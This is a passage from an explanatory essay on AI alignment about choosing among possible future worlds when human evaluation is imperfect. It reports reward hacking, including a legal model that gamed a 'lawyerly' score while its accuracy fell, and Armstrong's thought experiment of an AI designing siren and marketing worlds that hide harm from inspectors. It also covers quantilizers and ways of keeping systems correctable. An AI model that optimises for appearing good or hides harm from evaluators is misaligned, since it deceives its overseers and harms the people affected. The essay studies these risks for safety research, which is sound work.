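Giving the helper an opponent is the safeguard with the most direct evidence. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people with mainstream beliefs switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates. For people with sceptical beliefs, the two formats had similar effects. An opponent also won't help if both systems have the same blind spot, which is likely when they are copies of one model. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate, and their results give a reason to mix models. When all seven were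 the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% against 8.6%). On mixed panels, they gave up a wrong answer more often than a right one (27.8% against 11.1%).

Another safeguard is to have the helper supply evidence without saying what to conclude. Jain and colleagues tested this on 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was unsure. People who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. The quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict did even better when the verdict was right, but worse than people without help when it was wrong. So a critic should probably show evaluators page 612 itself and leave out its opinion of which world is better, although the critic would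 still be choosing which page they see.

The benefit may disappear as evaluators gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who had become better at checking facts, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence made people less accurate than they were with no help. A designer would have to keep testing whether the help still works.

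Evaluators can also check some of the helper's claims, though they will make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates how often a check passes a false claim from how often a person does the check incorrectly. Suppose a check catches 90% of false claims when done properly, people do it properly 80% of the time, and a check done improperly catches nothing. One check then catches 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of false claims, and two independent checks catch 92%. These checks would not catch a one-sided selection of true claims, since every claim would pass.

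A helper can steer evaluators by selecting what to show them, and this is easier to measure than to prevent. A designer can give one group of evaluators a helper that favours A and another group a helper that favours B. If 70% of the first group and 30% of the second choose A, the choice of helper shifts the result by 40 points, and neither figure is good evidence of what people value. If 25% and 20% choose A, most evaluators prefer B whichever helper they get.

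## Choosing a world when the ranking is imperfect

The ranking will still contain errors. Most of them don't matter, because the system chooses only one world. But a search for the highest score tends to find worlds whose scores are too high, so an error that is rare in a sample can change which world the system chooses.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a system with three possible outputs. Two appear 49% of the time each and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears only 2% of the time and has a true acceptability of 0.4, but a flaw in the learned score ranks it first. Tested on random pairs of outputs, the score would get only about 4% of them wrong. The table shows what happens if the system draws several outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one.

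| Outputs drawn | Chance that the worst output wins | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 50 | 64% | 0.58 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

A little searching helps because the system usually finds the best output. After four draws, more searching makes the result worse, although the score is the same throughout.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

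In 2014, Stuart Armstrong described how this could happen with whole worlds. He imagined an evil superintelligent AI constrained so tightly that it can only design future worlds, show them to people, and provide a plan for creating any world they approve. It carries out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds.

People judge these worlds by what Armstrong calls their *inspection criteria*, which include their values, how they follow up first impressions, the statistics they look at and any tricks they have for finding out what is really going on. These criteria are far simpler than a whole future universe, so the AI has plenty of room to hide suffering where nobody will look. The result is a *siren world*, a terrible place to live that looks irresistible when people inspect it.

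The evil AI only serves to show that siren worlds are possible. If they are, an unlimited search through all possible worlds will find them even though nobody designed them. Armstrong accepts that they may be much rarer than good worlds, since a siren world has to contain both the harm and everything needed to conceal it. But he also worries about *marketing worlds*, which rank highest because they are the best at seeming good. For example, a world where people constantly announce that they are happy, in case somebody is watching, could score higher than a world where people are happier but don't announce it.

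Adding more inspection would remove many bad worlds, but it doesn't solve this. Suppose a designer filters worlds by a summary, runs an automated check on those that pass, and then has a person inspect the remaining ones with an AI helper. The search then selects the world that does best on all three tests together, so if the helper always finds clauses like the one on page 612, that world's faults will be somewhere the helper doesn't look.

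### Whether looking better makes a world worse

One reader objected that Armstrong's conclusion didn't follow. The best-looking world is probably not the best one, but it need not be worse than average. If looks and value are unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the best-looking one should on average be as good as one picked at random. In practice it should be better, because people choose their inspection criteria to track what they value.

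Armstrong answered with another thought experiment. Two superintelligences compete for the highest score on an outside observer's scale. One has a population of happy people whom it mostly leaves alone. The other has puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything, and the observer can't tell them from real people. The second should win, because it can devote everything to the score, while the first has to let people live their own lives.

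A calculation shows when each of them is right. Suppose that comfort, health and control over institutions have to share 20 points, perhaps because they all use the same resources. With control counting double, and evaluators who don't notice it,

true value = comfort + health + 2 × control = 20 + control

apparent value = comfort + health = 20 − control

Each one-point gain in apparent value now lowers true value by one point. The best-looking world, with comfort 10, health 10 and control 0, has the lowest true value, 20. If all combinations of whole-number scores from 0 to 10 that add up to 20 are equally likely, the average true value is 26.7.

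Without the shared limit, each score can be anything from 0 to 10, regardless of the others. The best-looking worlds still score 10 for comfort and health, but their control scores now average 5, so they are worth 30 on average. The average world is worth 20, so the objection holds in this case.

More generally, if an extra point of comfort or health reduces control by c points, true value changes by 1 − 2c. Looking better therefore makes a world worse only when c is above one half. The disagreement is about how much is lost in unnoticed features when a world is made to look better. That loss is probably small at first and larger near the top of the ranking, because a system that has used up the ways of making people comfortable that take away little control has only those that take away more.

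### What happens to omitted features

In the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), people want more of every feature, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. An AI system pursues an objective that increases with some of the features and ignores the rest. The paper proves that if the system settles on a final state, each omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase the features in its objective.

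This happens to control when the worlds share 20 points. The theorem assumes that the system can always put more resources into the features it counts. If the limit were 25 points and no score could go above 10, comfort and health would reach their maximum with 5 points left over, and control could stay at 5.

A feature's lowest level may not be very bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second result, that the outcome can become as bad as you like whichever features the objective includes, requires two further conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, the omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds in some cases, such as when each extra unit of a feature is worth less and less compared with what must be given up to get it. It doesn't hold in the 20-point example, where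 moving a point from comfort to control is always an improvement, so that example fits their first result but not the second.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with 5 for each. A system that counts only revenue and engagement can raise each to about 7.1 by driving the other two to zero, which gives a total of 14.1. They find that true value rises at first and then falls, and that people eventually end up worse off than at the start, whichever two scores the system counts.

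Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a highly capable system to prevent a catastrophe. In their model, random behaviour is safe because it achieves very little, and the danger comes from competence. They prove that the system needs at least this much information about people's values:

bits needed = information factor / chance that an outcome is attainable

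The information factor grows as safe outcomes become harder to identify. To find the minimum information the system needs, divide this factor by the highest chance that any one outcome is attainable. The system needs more information when that chance is low because any particular safe outcome may be impossible, so it must know many alternatives. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and optimising an arbitrary goal would score about 0.01. The information factor is then 2.3 bits. If each outcome has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the system needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so people would have to answer at least 2.3 million of them.

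The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives the system no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues argue that letting the system generalise between similar outcomes wouldn't help much, but they show this only for a special case. A learner that scores worlds by thirty feature weights generalises much more than that and could manage with far fewer answers, but it would depend on having the right features.

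### Measurements from language models

The direct evidence comes from training language models against learned rewards, or using those rewards to pick a response. In a 2023 study, Leo Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of human judgement. As optimisation against a learned copy of that model increased, the fixed model's score first rose and then fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much additional comparison data helps. A model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the human judge. Smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, then chose the response they rated highest from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true reward they reached grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons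 to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

Their theory also implies that the number of candidates worth searching grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. A few thousand comparisons therefore don't justify searching 10^100 worlds. Real evaluators may all overlook the same feature, which could make the problem worse.

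The closest measured counterpart to a marketing world may be the legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026). After training, its accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Meanwhile, its answers became 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and their score for looking lawyerly rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

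Optimising an imperfect score doesn't always end like this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding the same constant to every score makes them all wrong but does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways true reward may change as optimisation increases: it may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then recover, or fall from the start. In the three-feature example, true reward rises steadily if there is no shared limit and falls from the start if there is one.

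Ordinary tests may not show which pattern to expect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before giving a score. These models did better than simpler ones in validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when another model trained against them.

### Accepting the first good-enough world

Armstrong proposes searching less hard. The system could pick at random from all the worlds that people would call really good, rather than choosing the highest-ranked one. A commenter suggested that it take the first really good world it finds.

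To show why this might work, Armstrong supposed that 1 world in 10^100 is acceptable and 1 in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. A system that stops at the first world to pass inspection then has about a 1 in 10^20 chance of choosing a bad one. A system that examines 10^102 random worlds and takes the best-looking will find about 100 acceptable ones, with only a 1 in 10^18 chance that the sample includes a bad one. If it examines 10^122 worlds, however, it will find about 100 siren or marketing worlds, and one of those will rank highest. Nobody knows the real proportions, though, and no system could examine 10^100 worlds one by one.

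The designer also needs a standard for "good enough", which comparisons alone don't provide. One solution is to accept a world only if people clearly prefer it to something they know well, such as the world today.

A more serious problem is that this remedy relies on most good-looking worlds being good. The table gives the average true value under different rules when all possible whole-number scores are equally likely.

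| Rule | Features share 20 points | No shared limit |
|---|---|---|
| Take any world | 26.7 | 20 |
| Take the first with apparent value of at least 16 | 22.7 | 27.3 |
| Take the first with apparent value of at least 18 | 21.3 | 28.7 |
| Take the best-looking | 20 | 30 |

Choosing a world that looks good enough loses a few points when there is no shared limit. Under the shared limit, it does less damage than choosing the best-looking world but is still worse than ignoring how worlds look. If every comfortable world became comfortable by taking away people's control, the designer has to find out about control, because no way of using the apparent ranking will identify the better worlds.

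### Searching fewer worlds

Armstrong also suggests considering only the worlds that could result from 25 yes-or-no decisions, such as which charities to support or which of 25 AI systems to switch on. That gives 2^25 worlds, or about 33 million. With proportions like those above, 33 million random worlds would almost certainly include neither siren worlds nor acceptable ones. Armstrong expects the worlds that result from these decisions to be better than random ones because people already think the decisions are important.

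As a further reason, the reader who objected earlier noted that plausible worlds are partly the work of people trying to make things go well, so human values, including those the inspection criteria leave out, have already shaped them. This wouldn't be true if one of the 25 AI systems were trying to produce worlds that pass inspection, but Armstrong explicitly rules that out.

However, much better worlds may lie outside the 33 million. Whoever picks the 25 decisions limits what the search can find. If none of those decisions affects who runs the country, every world on the list may have World A's council. And 33 million worlds are still far too many for people to inspect. At a minute each, it would take one person about 280 years of full-time work.

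### Picking at random from the better worlds

A *quantilizer* selects at random from the top part of a trusted range of options, called the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Jessica Taylor's work on the idea, suggests a base distribution of actions weighted by how likely a human would be to take them. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%, and Taylor proves that its expected harm is at most 10 times that of following the base distribution, or at most 100 times for the top 1%. So if 1 in 10,000 plans in the base distribution would lead to disaster, a system that picks from the top 1% will choose such a plan at most 1% of the time, even if all of them rank near the top.

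*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely to be fine, while a determined search for the "best" apple could end at the rotten one. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. People have a lot of experience with ordinary plans but none with choosing civilisations.

The designer has to decide how selective to be. According to the essay *when to use quantilization*, the guaranteed value is the average score of the top fraction q, minus the average hidden loss in the base distribution divided by q. Here are some invented figures with an average hidden loss of 0.02 points:

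| Share of plans the system picks from | Average score | Largest expected hidden loss | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 0.02 | 4.98 |
| Top 10% | 10 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Top 1% | 15 | 2 | 13 |
| Top 0.1% | 18 | 20 | −2 |

Of these, the top 1% gives the best guarantee. Penalising unusual plans and then maximising is not a safe substitute, because the system would still choose a single plan, which could contain all of the hidden loss.

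Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when hidden effects can be extremely bad but not extremely good. If there is a limit to how bad they can be, the system may as well choose the highest-scoring plan. If they can be extreme in both directions, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee, because even a quantilizer could lose huge hidden benefits by avoiding the low-scoring plans that produce them. According to the essay, this last case is realistic for fully general tasks, and choosing a whole world is surely one of those.

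Taylor also shows that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. In ten successive choices from the top 10%, each action can become 10 times as likely as in the base distribution, so a particular sequence can become 10 billion times as likely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting optimisation in this way would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile. That may be right for everyday systems, but a designer who chooses a world only once has much more reason to sacrifice performance for safety.

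### Choosing what no alternative reliably beats

All of these rules use fitted scores. Paul Christiano's *Optimizing with comparisons* proposes using the comparisons directly, as a game in which two players each propose a world and the player whose world people prefer wins. The system plays the *minimax* strategy, which does best against the strongest opponent. As a result, it chooses only worlds that no alternative reliably outperforms, meaning that for any rival, the chosen world does better than the rival against some other plausible world.

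Suppose again that 77% of people choose X over Y, 65% choose Y over Z, and 65% choose Z over X. The fitted scores put X first, but the minimax strategy is to pick Z 47% of the time and X and Y about 26% each. Z comes up most often because it beats X, which has the largest winning margin. No opponent can expect to beat this mixture more than half the time.

Christiano is content with this rule for most uses, even if people say only which option is better and not by how much. But it is hard to defend deciding a civilisation's future by lottery when the designer could ask people more about X, Y and Z. The rule also doesn't protect against features that evaluators miss. If they overlook control, for example, the system would choose A every time.

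### Being cautious about unknown weights

Being cautious is not straightforward, even when the learner knows it has a gap. In the earlier correction, A was worth 16 + 2w, B was worth 13 + 7w and C was worth 10 + 8w, where w, the weight on control, could be anything from 0 to 3.

| World | Lowest possible value | Average value | Most it could fall short of the best world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 19 | 12 |
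| B | 13 | 23.5 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 22 | 6 |

A system that looked only at the lowest possible value would choose A, because A loses least if control turns out to be worthless. B has the lowest maximum *regret*, shown in the last column, because it is never more than 3 points worse than the best choice. B also has the highest average. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also treats the learned reward as uncertain, but for training language models.

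Extreme caution rules out every action a system could take. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people who assume the worst about how the system will treat features missing from its objective should switch it off immediately, so they gain nothing from it.

The learner also needs a way to identify which of its scores are uncertain. One method is to train several reward models and rely less on scores where they disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies pessimism to choosing the best of several responses, cites evidence that using several models reduces the exploitation of bad scores but doesn't eliminate it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that models with the same initial training make correlated errors, which may be part of the reason. If all the models learned from evaluators who overlooked control, they would probably all rank A highest.

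### Changing the world in small steps

A designer may not have to choose a complete world at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system in their model can safely pursue an incomplete objective if it leaves the omitted features unchanged. If control stays at 5, every extra point of comfort or health is a real gain. But nobody has a list of the omitted features, so the designer would have to limit all changes to the world, including ones people want.

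Their other remedy is to keep updating the objective. At each step, the objective covers the features that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and people revise it before the system has changed the world much. This guarantees improvement if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and leaves them able to correct it. In the model, combining the two remedies eventually leads to the best possible state.

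For World B, this would mean taking a first step towards it, letting people live with the result, and asking them again. People who skimmed past a sentence about who runs the country might notice the problem the first time they tried to vote. This slows progress towards a world that may have been good all along. Some steps also prevent any further ones. Once World A's council is in power, nobody can remove it, so a designer using this method should reject World A however high it ranks.
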